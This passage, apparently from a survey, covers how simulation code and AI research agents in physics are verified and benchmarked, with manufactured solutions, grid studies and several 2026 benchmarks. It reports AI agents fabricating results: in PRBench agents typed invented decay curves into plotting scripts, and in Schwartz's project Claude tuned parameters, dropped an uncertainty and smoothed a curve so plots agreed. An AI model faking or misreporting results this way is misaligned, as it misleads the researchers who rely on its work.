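Conditions of this kind work with any simulator, but they detect only errors that affect what they measure. All five diffusion files would pass a condition that the concentration must rise from left to right. Reading the files would be enough to reject four of them, but not to detect a mesh that is too coarse.

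QMP-Bench applies both kinds of check to research-level physics. *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes 100 tasks from 21 published articles. The system receives an article's text and has to write a simulation that reproduces one of the article's figures. Models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 generally got fewer than half of the scripts to run when they used a simple loop of running and fixing the code.

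Some scripts ran but simulated the wrong system. One task involved electrons hopping between sites on two connected chains, with an average of one electron per site. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4 set the wrong number of electrons. In another, it defined the hopping in a way that made the energy operator non-Hermitian, so the energies were not guaranteed to be real.

Deng and colleagues' own system, PhysVEC, also checks the script against a rubric and tests it on cases with known answers, such as systems small enough to solve exactly. It reproduced more results correctly than the simpler agents, but the researchers tested physical validity on only five of the 100 tasks. PhysVEC also had rubrics written by people, which state the physical system and its important parameters, while the simpler agents had no such help. Part of PhysVEC's advantage may therefore come from having a correct specification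 to check against, which also made the verifier's reports useful in MooseBench.

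## Whether a simulation's reported numbers can be trusted

A simulation file can have perfect intent fidelity and still produce wrong numbers. The program may contain a mistake, the grid may be too coarse, or the equations may leave out something that matters in the real system. Verification checks the program and the grid, and validation checks the equations.

### A problem with a known answer

To test a program with the method of manufactured solutions, a tester picks a function, works out which problem it solves, and gives the program that problem to see how closely its output matches the function.

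Take the equation −*u*″ = *f* between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, with *u* = 0 at both ends. It describes, for example, the steady temperature in a rod with a heat source *f*. The tester chooses *u* = sin(π*x*), which is zero at both ends, and differentiates it twice to find the source:

$$u''=-\pi^2\sin(\pi x),\qquad f=-u''=\pi^2\sin(\pi x).$$

The program receives only *f* and has to recover *u*. A standard method divides the rod into intervals of length *h* and approximates the second derivative from neighbouring values:

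$$\frac{-u_{i-1}+2u_i-u_{i+1}}{h^2}=f(x_i).$$

This method is second-order, meaning that its error shrinks in proportion to *h*² on fine grids. Halving *h* should therefore divide the error by four. The exact solution peaks at 1, and a correct program behaves as expected. The table also shows a faulty program that multiplies *u*″ by 1.1:

| Intervals | Correct program, peak | Error | Faulty program, peak | Error |
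|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0530 | 0.0530 | 0.9573 | 0.0427 |
| 8 | 1.0130 | 0.0130 | 0.9209 | 0.0791 |
| 16 | 1.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.9120 | 0.0880 |
| 32 | 1.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.9098 | 0.0902 |

The faulty program's results also converge. Each change from one grid to the next is about a quarter of the previous change, so refining the grid alone would show textbook convergence. But the results converge to 0.909, and only comparison with the known answer reveals the mistake. *FrFNO* (2026), a paper on a neural equation solver, makes the same point that refining the mesh shows only whether a program's results are consistent with each other. One of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested noted that neither its mesh check nor its energy check could detect a constant error in a coefficient.

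*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) cites a real case in which two versions of a solver passed a mesh study even though their physics was wrong. It also examines programs written by language models. One, by Qwen 3.8, returned "not a number" for the electric potential but still ended with the exit code that normally signals success.

A program can fail a test because the manufactured solution was badly chosen, so a failure is a reason to check the test as well as the program. In *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks* (2026), one choice of exponent in the prescribed function made the errors grow as the grid became finer. The final version of the test gave a convergence order of 1.99 on the finest grids, close to the expected 2.

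Benchmarks can use manufactured solutions as answer keys. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) hides the function chosen as the solution and compares the generated solver's output with it. On one problem, the relative error limit was one part in a million, and the solver's error was about 150 times smaller.

### A grid study

A manufactured solution tests the program, but a particular run can still use too coarse a grid. Engineers check for this by repeating the run on finer grids. Suppose a simulation of air flowing past an object gives drag coefficients of 0.900, 0.960 and 0.975, with the grid spacing halved each time. The result changes by 0.060 and then by 0.015. If the error is proportional to *h*ᵖ, the ratio of these changes is 2ᵖ, so the observed order is

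$$p=\log_2\frac{0.960-0.900}{0.975-0.960}=\log_2 4=2 .$$

This matches a second-order method, which suggests that the trend is regular enough to extend. Each further halving would add a quarter of the previous change, and the sum of all these additions gives the extrapolated value:

$$0.975+\frac{0.015}{2^2-1}=0.980 .$$

The result on the finest grid is therefore about 0.5% too low. Engineers often report a grid convergence index, which is the estimated error multiplied by a safety factor, commonly 1.25. Here the index is 1.25 × 0.005/0.975, or about 0.64%.

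Validation comes next. Suppose a wind-tunnel measurement gives 0.950 ± 0.010. The middle grid's 0.960 is just within that range, so an engineer who ran only that grid might conclude that the equations describe the flow well. But the extrapolated 0.980 is outside the range. The middle grid's result agreed with the measurement only because the grid error partly cancelled an error in the equations.

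### Missing physics and the newest agents

Current agents are much better at spotting a coarse grid than at coping with missing physics. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asked agents to measure how a plate conducts, stores and loses heat. Each agent saw one heating experiment, could design four more, and fitted a supplied simulator to the temperatures. It then reported each property with a range it was 95% sure contained the true value. In some tasks the simulator's default grid was too coarse, and in others the simulator lacked something that affected the plate, such as a glued joint or a conductivity that rises with temperature. The "real" plate was a more detailed simulation, so the researchers knew the true values exactly.

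The current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra did well or nearly perfectly when only the grid was at fault. When physics was missing, the results at default reasoning effort were very different:

| Model | Ranges that contained the true value |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% |
| Three open-weight models | 20–38% |

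Neither a good fit nor an accurate prediction guaranteed that the reported properties were correct. In one example, the best fit looked nearly perfect but gave a conductivity 12% too low, because the wrong value made up for the missing joint. The current Claude models and Astra predicted a hidden measurement to within their stated range in all of these runs, including those where they reported wrong properties.

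Astra and Fable succeeded largely by designing experiments in which the simulator was accurate. In one task, a plate's conductivity rose with temperature and was 0.70 at room temperature. Opus heated the plate strongly every time and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra also heated it gently, which kept it near room temperature, and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Telling the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges made no difference.

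More reasoning helped some models. Opus's coverage rose from 62% to 97% at its "xhigh" setting, where it wrote about 13 times as much, so the default scores understate what Opus can do. The study covers only one type of experiment and has no human results for comparison.

### Separate scores for execution, accuracy and convergence

Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *CFDLLMBench*, turned these checks into scores for computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of flowing liquids and gases. In one part of the benchmark, models write programs for 24 problems, and each program receives three scores:

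- Execution: 1 if the program runs, 0 if it does not.
- Accuracy: 1 if the normalised mean squared error is at most 10%, 0.5 if it is at most 30%, and otherwise 0.
- Convergence: 1 if the error falls when the grid and time step are refined, otherwise 0.

A problem counts as solved only with full marks on all three. The accuracy limit is looser than it sounds, because the error is squared:

$$\text{NMSE}=\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}.$$

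An NMSE of 10% allows a typical deviation of √0.1, or about 32% of the solution's size. The faulty rod program has an NMSE below 1% on every grid, so it would easily pass the accuracy check. But it would fail the convergence check, because its error grows as the grid becomes finer.

Most commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 wrote programs that ran for over 60% of the problems, but the best model from that period solved only 14%. Another part of the benchmark requires complete OpenFOAM simulations but has no convergence check. On its 110 basic cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working in a specialised agent, produced simulations that ran in 84% of cases but ran with an accurate result in only 34%.

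These scores are now out of date. *CAE-Bench* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same 24 programming problems, and six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, earned full marks on all of them. The adapted version doesn't test convergence, but it has a stricter accuracy limit, with full marks only for errors of 5% or less.

### Solvers that have to work on new inputs

An agent can pass a test on a fixed problem with a program that works only for that problem. In 56 of its 80 tasks, CAE-Bench therefore requires the agent to write a solver for a whole class of problems, which the evaluators then run unchanged on inputs the agent has not seen. The heat-conduction task, for instance, has 32 cases with different shapes, conductivities, heat sources and boundary conditions.

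The example outputs that the agent receives have the right format but contain random numbers. It never sees a correct answer during development, so it has to verify the solver itself. A case earns full marks for an error up to 5%, and the score then falls steadily to zero at 10%. The average scores out of 100 were:

| Model | Fixed problems | Varying inputs, given equations | Varying inputs, fluid mechanics |
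|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100 | 87 | 41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100 | 78 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97 | 87 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92 | 55 | 26 |

Even full marks on the public cases were a poor guide to performance on the hidden cases. GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks on the public cases for 22 tasks that also had hidden cases, but its solvers for those tasks averaged only 67 on the hidden ones. Most of the OpenAI models' zero scores came from runs that finished and produced valid files with inaccurate numbers.

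Zhou and colleagues conclude that current agents can't develop reusable solvers without human involvement, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The models in the table ran at medium effort, except DeepSeek, which ran at high, and had 30 to 120 minutes per task. Some tasks also let the agent choose the equations, so a low score can reflect a different physical model rather than an inaccurate solution. Zhou and colleagues have not independently verified all their reference results, and audits of other benchmarks found many faulty reference results. The hidden cases also cover a wider range of conditions than the public ones, which explains part of the gap.

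### Can someone else recompute the result?

An accurate simulation is of little use to a reviewer who can't tell which run produced a reported number. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UrbanWind-AgentBench, which tests whether reported numbers can be traced to their runs in simulations of wind in cities. The benchmark has 200 tasks, and the researchers tested agents on 30 that had independent reference results.

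Each task comes with a contract that lists what may vary, what must stay fixed, which numerical limits apply and which files the agent must deliver. One task compares ground roughness values of 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2 metres. The wind speed, wind direction, mesh and turbulence model must stay the same. If the agent changes the wind speed in one run, all three simulations can still finish, but the comparison no longer isolates the effect of roughness.

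The structural score gives up to 60 points for complete and readable files, records of the commands and software, raw solver output, and links from each reported number to its source. For the numerical score, worth up to 40 points, a separate program recomputes the results from the raw output after the agent stops and compares them with the reference. In the roughness task, 8 of the 40 points are for format and limits, 12 for recomputation and 20 for agreement with hidden reference values.

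The base agent reached at least 60 points on 28 of the 30 tasks but earned numerical credit on only 6. In one task it ran all three simulations but omitted the first simulation's raw velocity data from its list of evidence, so the scorer couldn't recompute the result.

Qu and colleagues also built WindPilot, a harness that compares the agent's files with the contract and the raw data, has a language model review the evidence, and sends any problems back to the agent. With WindPilot, the number of tasks that earned numerical credit rose from 6 to 17, and the mean score rose from 62.5 to 72.5. Feedback seems to have mattered more than instructions. An earlier version that only isolated the agent's workspace and added the contract to the prompt scored 62.3 on 28 tasks, compared with 62.6 for the base agent.

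Qu and colleagues call a result "usable" if its numerical score is above zero, so a usable result may still be inaccurate. On the task with the missing velocity data, WindPilot earned 25 of the 40 numerical points, all for evidence and recomputation. It earned none of the 15 points available on this type of task for agreement with the reference. Only three of the 30 tasks received full marks. The references are also simulations, so even full marks would not validate a result against real wind.

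Much of the improvement came from better record-keeping. Of the 101 distinct errors that WindPilot's automatic checks found, 62 were missing or unreadable files and 15 were mismatches between the report and the raw data. The mean score rose from 56.5 to 75.0 on tasks about inflow and boundary conditions, but only from 67.4 to 68.6 on full flow simulations.

The researchers tested their own framework on their own benchmark, so the framework's checks fit what the benchmark rewards. Each task ran only once per condition. Both agents used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored well below the leading models on CAE-Bench, so stronger models might earn numerical credit more often without extra checks.

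*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) also ignores the agent's report of success and recomputes the result, where possible under operating conditions the agent didn't see.

### Mesh checks and image inspection inside an agent

An agent can also apply such checks before it draws conclusions. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans a flow study, runs it in OpenFOAM and drafts a paper. It requires a mesh-independence check, because an effect that disappears on a finer mesh comes from the mesh, not the flow. The system repeats a run on a mesh that is about 10% finer near walls and 5% finer elsewhere, and flags for further analysis any quantity that changes by more than 5%.

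This is a weak test because such a small refinement changes the result very little. In the drag example, reducing the coarsest grid's spacing by 10% would change the result from 0.900 to about 0.915. This 1.7% change is well under the limit, even though the coarsest grid's true error is about 8%. Halving the spacing would change the result by 6.7%, which the test would flag.

The system also draws pictures of the flow, and a vision-language model compares them with the request. A picture often makes it obvious that the object has the wrong shape or that an expected vortex is missing, even when the solver's log looks normal. In a study of air flowing over a step, this inspection exposed a mistake in the script that calculated where the flow rejoins the wall. The system then declined to rank the turbulence models it had been comparing.

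To test the inspection, the researchers planted 16 failures in simulations that had passed, and the model flagged 14. It found all 12 cases of missing outputs, implausible magnitudes and broken post-processing, although an ordinary program could catch some of these, such as files full of zeros. It found only two of the four runs that had stopped too early, because a flow that is still developing can look finished. *CFD Forge* (2026) includes a turbulent flow around a cube to test whether its acceptance checks can tell a developing flow from a finished one.

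AI CFD Scientist also searched for a correction to a standard turbulence model. After 44 attempts, it had reduced the error in wall friction by 7.89% for flow over a series of hills. It used the same reference data to guide the search and score the result, and nobody has tried the correction on another shape. The result is therefore a calibration to known data, and validating the correction would require data not used in the search.

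Engineers can do the inspection themselves without repeating it for every run. In *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), an engineer checked the meshes, boundaries and outputs for three fuel-injector designs. A coding agent then applied the approved procedure to 137 more. All the runs finished, but the study doesn't compare their results with measurements.

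### Why cost belongs in the score

Greater accuracy takes more computing time. In three dimensions, halving the grid spacing gives eight times as many cells, and many methods then also need twice as many time steps. One more refinement in the drag example would reduce the error from 0.5% to about 0.13% but take roughly 16 times as much computing time. An engineer who needs an accuracy of 1% should stop at the third grid, but a benchmark that scored accuracy alone would reward further refinement. PDEAgent-Bench deals with this by failing solvers that exceed a time limit, which was three times the baseline's running time in one published example.

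*SimulCost* measures cost directly. Models choose settings such as the grid spacing, the time step or the tolerance at which a solver stops, one setting at a time. For 11 of its 12 simulators, the benchmark counts the main arithmetic operations, so the cost doesn't depend on the computer. The score for a successful task is

$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{\text{reference cost}}{\text{cost of the model's choices}},$$

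and a result outside the required accuracy scores zero. The reference comes from a scan, a simple program that tries a series of values in order. When the model has only one guess, the reference cost is that of the cheapest adequate setting the scan found. When the model may make up to ten trials, it is the total cost of the scan.

With one guess, the five models succeeded on 45% to 62% of tasks, and on 34% to 50% when the accuracy requirement was strictest. Their successful guesses typically used two to six times as much computation as the reference. With repeated trials they succeeded on 66% to 81%, but on average used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as the scan. Some models skipped intermediate grids to save computation and accepted results that had not converged. Others started with an unnecessarily fine grid and then changed it only slightly.

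The newest model in the study was GPT-5, and none of the models could call a search program in the main tests. A current agent could write one itself, but the program would still need a sensible starting point. When models in the study supplied the first guess for a search program, the success rate rose by 8.6%, but the amount of computation doubled because the guesses were finer than necessary.

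## Solving set problems versus carrying out physics research

A physicist rarely starts from a well-posed question. Much of a research project goes into deciding what to calculate, which approximations to use and whether to believe the result. Evaluators can therefore test three abilities: answering a set question, reproducing a published study from its text, and carrying out new research.

In autumn 2026, three groups each tested one ability of the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra running in Codex. Chandra and colleagues gave it the 50 theory problems of TheoPhysEval. UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (2026) required it to reproduce experiments from 93 published papers. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 56 projects that physicists had already carried out.

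| Test | What the agent receives | What it has to produce | GPT-6 Astra's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | A set question | The final answer | 98% |
| PaperBenchX | A paper and the software to reproduce it | A working reproduction of a key experiment | 14% |
| FrontierPhysics | A research goal | A method, numerical results and a manuscript | 23% |

The tests differ in their scoring rules as well as their tasks, so the gaps between these figures do not reflect difficulty alone. In all three tests, people chose the subject in advance, so none of the scores measures whether an agent can find a question worth asking.

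### Fifty unpublished problems

Chandra and colleagues wanted problems close to current research, with answers that were hard to guess and not yet published. They call this kind of work "turn-the-crank" research, which uses a known technique to extend a known result. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less.

Many contributors wrote problems by changing a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem asks for the Page time of a black hole, the moment when the entropy of its radiation stops rising. A published paper does a similar calculation in five dimensions, but the problem is set in four. The solver has to adapt the equations and then solve them numerically, taking care at the points where they become singular. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this. Two of the weaker agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional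 formulas unchanged.

The answers to many of the problems were formulas. Chandra and colleagues decided against having an LLM judge compare them, because it could have made mistakes of its own, and turned the formulas into numbers. One problem is about axions, hypothetical particles that can turn into photons by scattering off the electrons in a solid. The original question asked for a general formula for the rate. The final version adds a simple model of the solid, which amounts to

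$$L(E)=\frac{\pi}{2}\,E_0\,\delta(E-E_0),\qquad E_0=16.6\ \text{eV}.$$

Here *L* describes how readily the electrons absorb an energy *E*, and the formula allows only one value of *E*, 16.6 eV. The prompt also gives the strength of the axion's coupling to light, the refractive index and the axion's speed. The task is to calculate the rate for axion masses of 25 eV and 15 eV. A slow axion has hardly any energy beyond its mass, so the heavier one can supply 16.6 eV and the lighter one can't. The 15 eV case presumably tests whether the agent notices this threshold. Prompts also include values for irrelevant quantities, so the agent can't tell from the list which ones the formula needs.

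Using numbers doesn't remove every ambiguity. After the final runs, an automated check found two prompts that did not specify a convention, and Chandra and colleagues accepted every convention the agents had used.

They ran every agent on two tracks. Both allowed local tools such as a code interpreter, but only one allowed web search. The number of problems solved, out of 50, was:

| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
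|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost about $2.30 per problem. Its three extra successes could be due to chance, since each agent had only one run per track and the 95% confidence interval for 46 out of 50 is 81% to 98%. GLM did better without the web largely because a single sign error on the web track spread through a set of linked problems.

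Web search can cause mistakes. In one problem, Opus used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data specified in the prompt, an error it did not make without web search. But Astra did better with web search, failing only to find a differential equation that produces a given curve, a problem no agent solved. Without web search, it failed on three more problems and wrongly rejected two of those as impossible.

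The small difference between the tracks is surprising because many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. One uses notation that a human could understand only by looking up the source. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. But none of the answers to the problems was public at the time, as far as the researchers know. One solution has since appeared in print.

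The experts' use of AI tools is a greater concern, because their exchanges with those tools may have leaked some solutions. A reference solution could also contain a model's mistake, and a similar model that repeated the mistake would get credit.

### When the agent disagreed with the experts

Some of the reference solutions were wrong. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes a social media post by Suvrat Raju, one of TheoPhysEval's two coordinators. According to Raju, Astra's score was at first in the "late eighties", but the models, and Astra in particular, insisted that the experts' answers were wrong. In multiple cases the experts then found subtle errors deep in their calculations, and Astra's score rose to 98%.

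The paper confirms that experts corrected several reference solutions in Astra's favour, but it doesn't mention that the models argued for their answers. It also omits the first score and the number of corrections. If "late eighties" means 44 out of 50, about five problems changed, or a tenth of the collection.

A model's insistence that its answer is right is weak evidence by itself, because agents also defend wrong answers. The coding agent that simulated graphene growth, for example, defended its faulty result through three revisions. The stronger evidence is that the experts rechecked their calculations and found specific errors.

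The experts still decided which answers were right, so Tabarrok goes too far in concluding that the AI's answers had become the ground truth for testing the experts. They also seem to have rechecked mainly the problems on which Astra's answers differed from theirs. If Astra had matched a wrong reference solution, nobody would have had a reason to recheck it. The Yale audit of physics benchmarks had the same bias, which can only raise a model's score.

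The episode still allows a rough comparison with people. If about five reference solutions were wrong, the experts' first answers had an error rate of around 10%, compared with 2% for Astra. This supports Chandra and colleagues' view that the best agents now match world experts at concrete calculations. But the comparison wasn't controlled, because some of the experts' solutions came from old research notes and others involved AI.

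### Reproducing a published study

Someone who reproduces a study already knows the question and the result, but has to fill in whatever the paper leaves out. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 computational studies from more than 20 research groups at Peking University's School of Physics. An expert first reproduced each study and saved the data behind its figures. An AI agent then received the text of the paper and had to write the code from scratch. A second agent graded the work, giving 60% of the score for the accuracy of the data, 30% for the code, and 5% each for completeness and understanding of the method.

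The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for code, 21% for data and 92% for completeness, which gives

$$0.05\times78+0.30\times43+0.60\times21+0.05\times92=34 .$$

A run counted as a complete success only if it scored above 90% in all four categories, and no agent achieved that on any task. The headline score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that the agent reproduced a third of the papers.

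The agents often identified the right equations and then made a coding mistake that didn't stop the program from running. In a task on shaping laser pulses, the agent left out a reordering step before a Fourier transform. This moved the pulse 500 femtoseconds from its correct position, and the output window showed almost no light. In a nuclear physics task, the agent replaced a set of coupled equations with a much simpler one. The sizes of the nuclei came out reasonably well, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, against a tolerance of 0.5 MeV.

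Agents rarely worked backwards from a strange result to its cause. In one electrodynamics task, the scripts ran without an error message but produced no output. Qiu and colleagues report that agents typically accepted such results as valid.

In several tasks the agent invented data, although the instructions prohibited it. One task required a simulation of a chain of interacting quantum particles. The agent wrote most of the simulation, but its plotting scripts did not use it. Instead, they drew exponential curves with decay rates that the agent had typed in. Some of the resulting figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

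These results date from March 2026, and GPT-5.3-Codex now has several successors. No one appears to have published a rerun of PRBench with newer agents or an independent audit of its rubrics. A second expert verified each task before the tests, but similar reviews missed many errors in the physics benchmarks. Faulty rubrics might explain some of the low scores, though not the invented data or the empty output.

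PaperBenchX, a different test, shows how newer agents handle reproduction. Most of its research areas involve antennas, optics or other uses of electromagnetic waves, and agents must use each field's specialist software. When an agent has finished, the evaluators delete its output, rerun its code from scratch and grade only what the rerun produces. A rerun would still output numbers typed into the code, but the rubrics also require evidence such as simulator logs and raw output.

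Astra earned 59% of the available credit on average, but it passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 of the 93 papers. For 71 of the papers, no agent achieved a full reproduction. The agents often set up and ran a simulation successfully, then failed to show that the results supported the paper's claim.

The threshold leaves little room for errors in the rubrics. If criteria worth a tenth of the credit were wrong, even a perfect reproduction would fail. UniPat AI had two independent experts review each task, and it checked the rubrics on successful, partly successful and invalid reproductions. These checks make large errors less likely but don't rule them out.

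### From a given question to a supported conclusion

A test is closer to research when the agent knows the goal but has to find its own method. In *PRL-BENCH*, Miao, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 100 such tasks from recent theoretical and computational papers in *Physical Review Letters*. Each task gives the model a motivation and an objective. The model can run code but can't search the web, where it might find the original paper. *PhysMaster* (2025), which describes an agent system for physics, adds that the tasks don't use the papers' exact results, to reduce the risk of leakage.

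The best of six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44 out of 100. For most models, about half of the errors came from choosing the wrong formula or physical concept. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, 64% of errors were incomplete or unsupported answers after repeated attempts at a derivation.

PRL-Bench is closer to a set of long problems than to the end-to-end research that Miao and colleagues describe, because each task consists of subtasks with definite answers. The judge, GPT-5, also awarded points for intermediate results in the rubric, so a model that reached the right answer by another valid route could have lost points. The scores are probably also a poor guide to current agents. Newer agents solved almost all of the problems from Chandra and colleagues, who considered them more advanced on average than those in other collections.

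Mao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure*, scored partial progress separately from a complete answer. Their 50 tasks are mostly about light and matter on extremely short timescales. Each specifies a question and the physical setting, and the agent decides which calculations and checks would settle the question. One score, out of ten, adds up credit for 20 criteria. A second, from 0 to 4, rates how fully the investigation answers the question. An attempt gets a 4 only if it has all the essential evidence and respects the limits within which its conclusion holds.

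Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average score of 6.3 out of ten, but it fully settled the question in only 49 of 150 attempts (33%). It met 86% of the criteria for setting up the physics correctly but only 53% of those for explaining the mechanism behind the result. Across all seven models, 83 of the 229 attempts that scored at least eight out of ten still left the question partly open. An attempt can therefore score highly on the rubric and still lack one essential piece of evidence.

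Opus 5 settled 18% of the questions in all three attempts. If every question were equally hard, the expected share would be 0.327³, or about 3.5%. Its successes were therefore concentrated on particular questions, which it could settle fairly reliably. All these figures depend on an LLM judge. Physicists who checked a selection of the judge's decisions agreed with 76% of those on criteria linked to a complete answer.

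FrontierPhysics gives the agent the most freedom of these tests. Its tasks come from 42 physicists, who based them on their own projects, each of which had taken at least two weeks of work. The instructions resemble those a supervisor might give at the start of a project. The agent has to review the literature, choose a method, produce numerical results and write a manuscript. To pass, it must get the numbers right and meet every requirement the physicist considered essential.

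Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46 of its 168 attempts (27%), the highest share of any agent. It got the numbers right in 77, so 31 of those failed on something else. Astra passed 23% with reasoning effort at "max", but solved 98% of the TheoPhysEval problems with the same model, harness and setting.

Bad grading explains little of this gap. The physicists who wrote the tasks and the project's team reviewed 168 attempts that Astra made at a slightly lower effort setting. They found that nine had failed unfairly, and correcting these raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. In the Yale audit, however, the grader or the benchmark was at fault in most of the cases. Some caution is appropriate because these reviewers were judging their own benchmark, whereas the Yale auditors were outsiders.

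The reviewers also recorded why the attempts had failed, often giving more than one reason. They found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48% of the failures, poor physical intuition in 34%, weak use of the literature in 27% and misread instructions in 26%. Mistakes in the physics itself were less common. Agents often fell short on rigour by checking their work with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the work, so the check could not reveal the error. They typically showed poor intuition by overlooking the main source of error in an experiment, even though they understood that source well.

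People would probably fail many of these tasks under the same conditions. Each attempt was limited to ten hours, while the physicists reported that the original projects took about 270 days on average. Their own papers and manuscripts, where available, scored 96% on the parts of the rubrics that apply to a manuscript.

### Direction, judgement and checking in real research

These benchmarks all supply the research goal, so evidence about choosing one has to come from physicists who use AI in their own work. Agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, but Chandra and colleagues know of no comparable breakthrough by an autonomous agent in theoretical physics. They point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question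 into a calculation.

In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are poor at these earlier steps. When asked for new problems, agents concentrate on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. They also have trouble changing direction when a problem proves too hard, where a good researcher would look for a simpler problem that is just as interesting. The team acknowledges that it can't quantify these impressions and that other physicists may have different ones.

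Ansari and colleagues ran a more direct test by applying GPT-based agents to several open problems in theoretical physics. Agents of this kind had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures, but they made considerably less progress in physics and didn't fully solve any of the problems. This is evidence that success on set questions doesn't carry over to open ones. The test provides little evidence about how well agents choose a research direction, because the researchers picked the problems. They also report the test only briefly and without a human comparison, so it's unclear how much of the failure was due to the agents and how much to the difficulty of the problems.

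In February 2026, AI systems produced a result on a well-chosen problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had long assumed that one class of gluon collisions has zero probability in the simplest approximation. According to Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula that gives a nonzero probability for certain arrangements of the particles' motion, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. The proof matters because it can be checked step by step, whereas a conjectured formula might fit the known cases by chance.

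Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, discusses the gluon work in *Vibe physics* (2026). As he understood it, the model did the central calculation with considerable autonomy, but he thinks physicists still had to point it in the right direction. He was not involved in the project, so his account of how the work was divided is second-hand.

His own experiment provides the most detailed account of how a physicist directs and checks such work. In December 2025 he had Claude Opus 4.5 write a paper about the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. The goal was to correct the prediction at one point in the distribution of the debris's shapes, where the standard approximations break down. He deliberately picked a problem suitable for a second-year graduate student that he was confident he could solve himself. The leading models all failed when he asked them to write the whole paper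 from a single prompt. He then guided Claude through a plan of 102 tasks, using only text prompts.

Claude produced a professional-looking draft within three days, but Schwartz found that it had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree. For one plot, it dropped a source of uncertainty that seemed too large and then smoothed the curve. The correct plot in the final paper looks much the same, so he could not have identified the faked one by looking at it.

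The most serious error was in the formula the whole paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Claude also didn't know which checks to make, although it could do each standard check in about five minutes once Schwartz had named it. Reviews by other models helped, but in a few places Claude, GPT and Gemini all missed the same terms.

Schwartz estimates that the two-week project would have taken him three to five months without AI, or roughly six to ten times as long. This is one physicist's estimate for one problem, published by Anthropic, which makes Claude. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but his account shows why the checking still needed an expert. Although Claude derived the correct central formula once he told it which part was wrong, it had taken him hours to establish that the error was there.

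## How AI-written papers fare with expert readers

The draft that Claude wrote for Schwartz looked like a finished physics paper, yet its central formula was wrong. A paper can be good in one respect and bad in another, so readers have to judge four properties separately:

- Fluency means that the text reads smoothly and follows the conventions of its field.
- Soundness means that the methods and evidence support the conclusions, however good or bad the writing is.
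- Novelty means that the paper adds something researchers didn't already know.
- Significance means that the result, if true, would matter to other researchers.

This invented abstract is fluent but unsound:

> Drag on subsea cables remains a persistent challenge for offshore energy. Here we show that a shallow helical groove lowers the drag coefficient of a cylinder from 0.975 to 0.960. We simulated the smooth cylinder at a grid spacing of 1 mm and the grooved cylinder at 2 mm, to accommodate its more complex geometry. This 1.5% reduction offers a simple and scalable route to more resilient infrastructure.

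The engineers used different grids for the two cylinders. In the earlier drag example, halving the grid spacing raised the coefficient from 0.960 to 0.975, so the coarser grid could account for the whole reduction. If they ran both cylinders at 1 mm and the difference remained, this objection would no longer apply. The paper could still lack novelty if someone had already tested the groove, or significance if a 1.5% reduction wouldn't pay for the machining.

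A single overall score doesn't show how a paper did on each of these properties. Suppose a reviewer gives the groove paper 4 out of 4 for fluency, 1 for soundness, 3 for novelty and 4 for significance. The average is 3. A clumsy but correct paper with scores of 2, 4, 3 and 3 has the same average. Reviewers weigh the properties by their own judgement instead of averaging them, which makes the overall score even harder to interpret. Averaging also treats soundness as one merit among several, although a false result has little significance.

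### A generated paper at a workshop

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities, proposes ideas in machine learning, writes and runs the code, and writes the paper. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop invited negative results and accepted 70% of submissions. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

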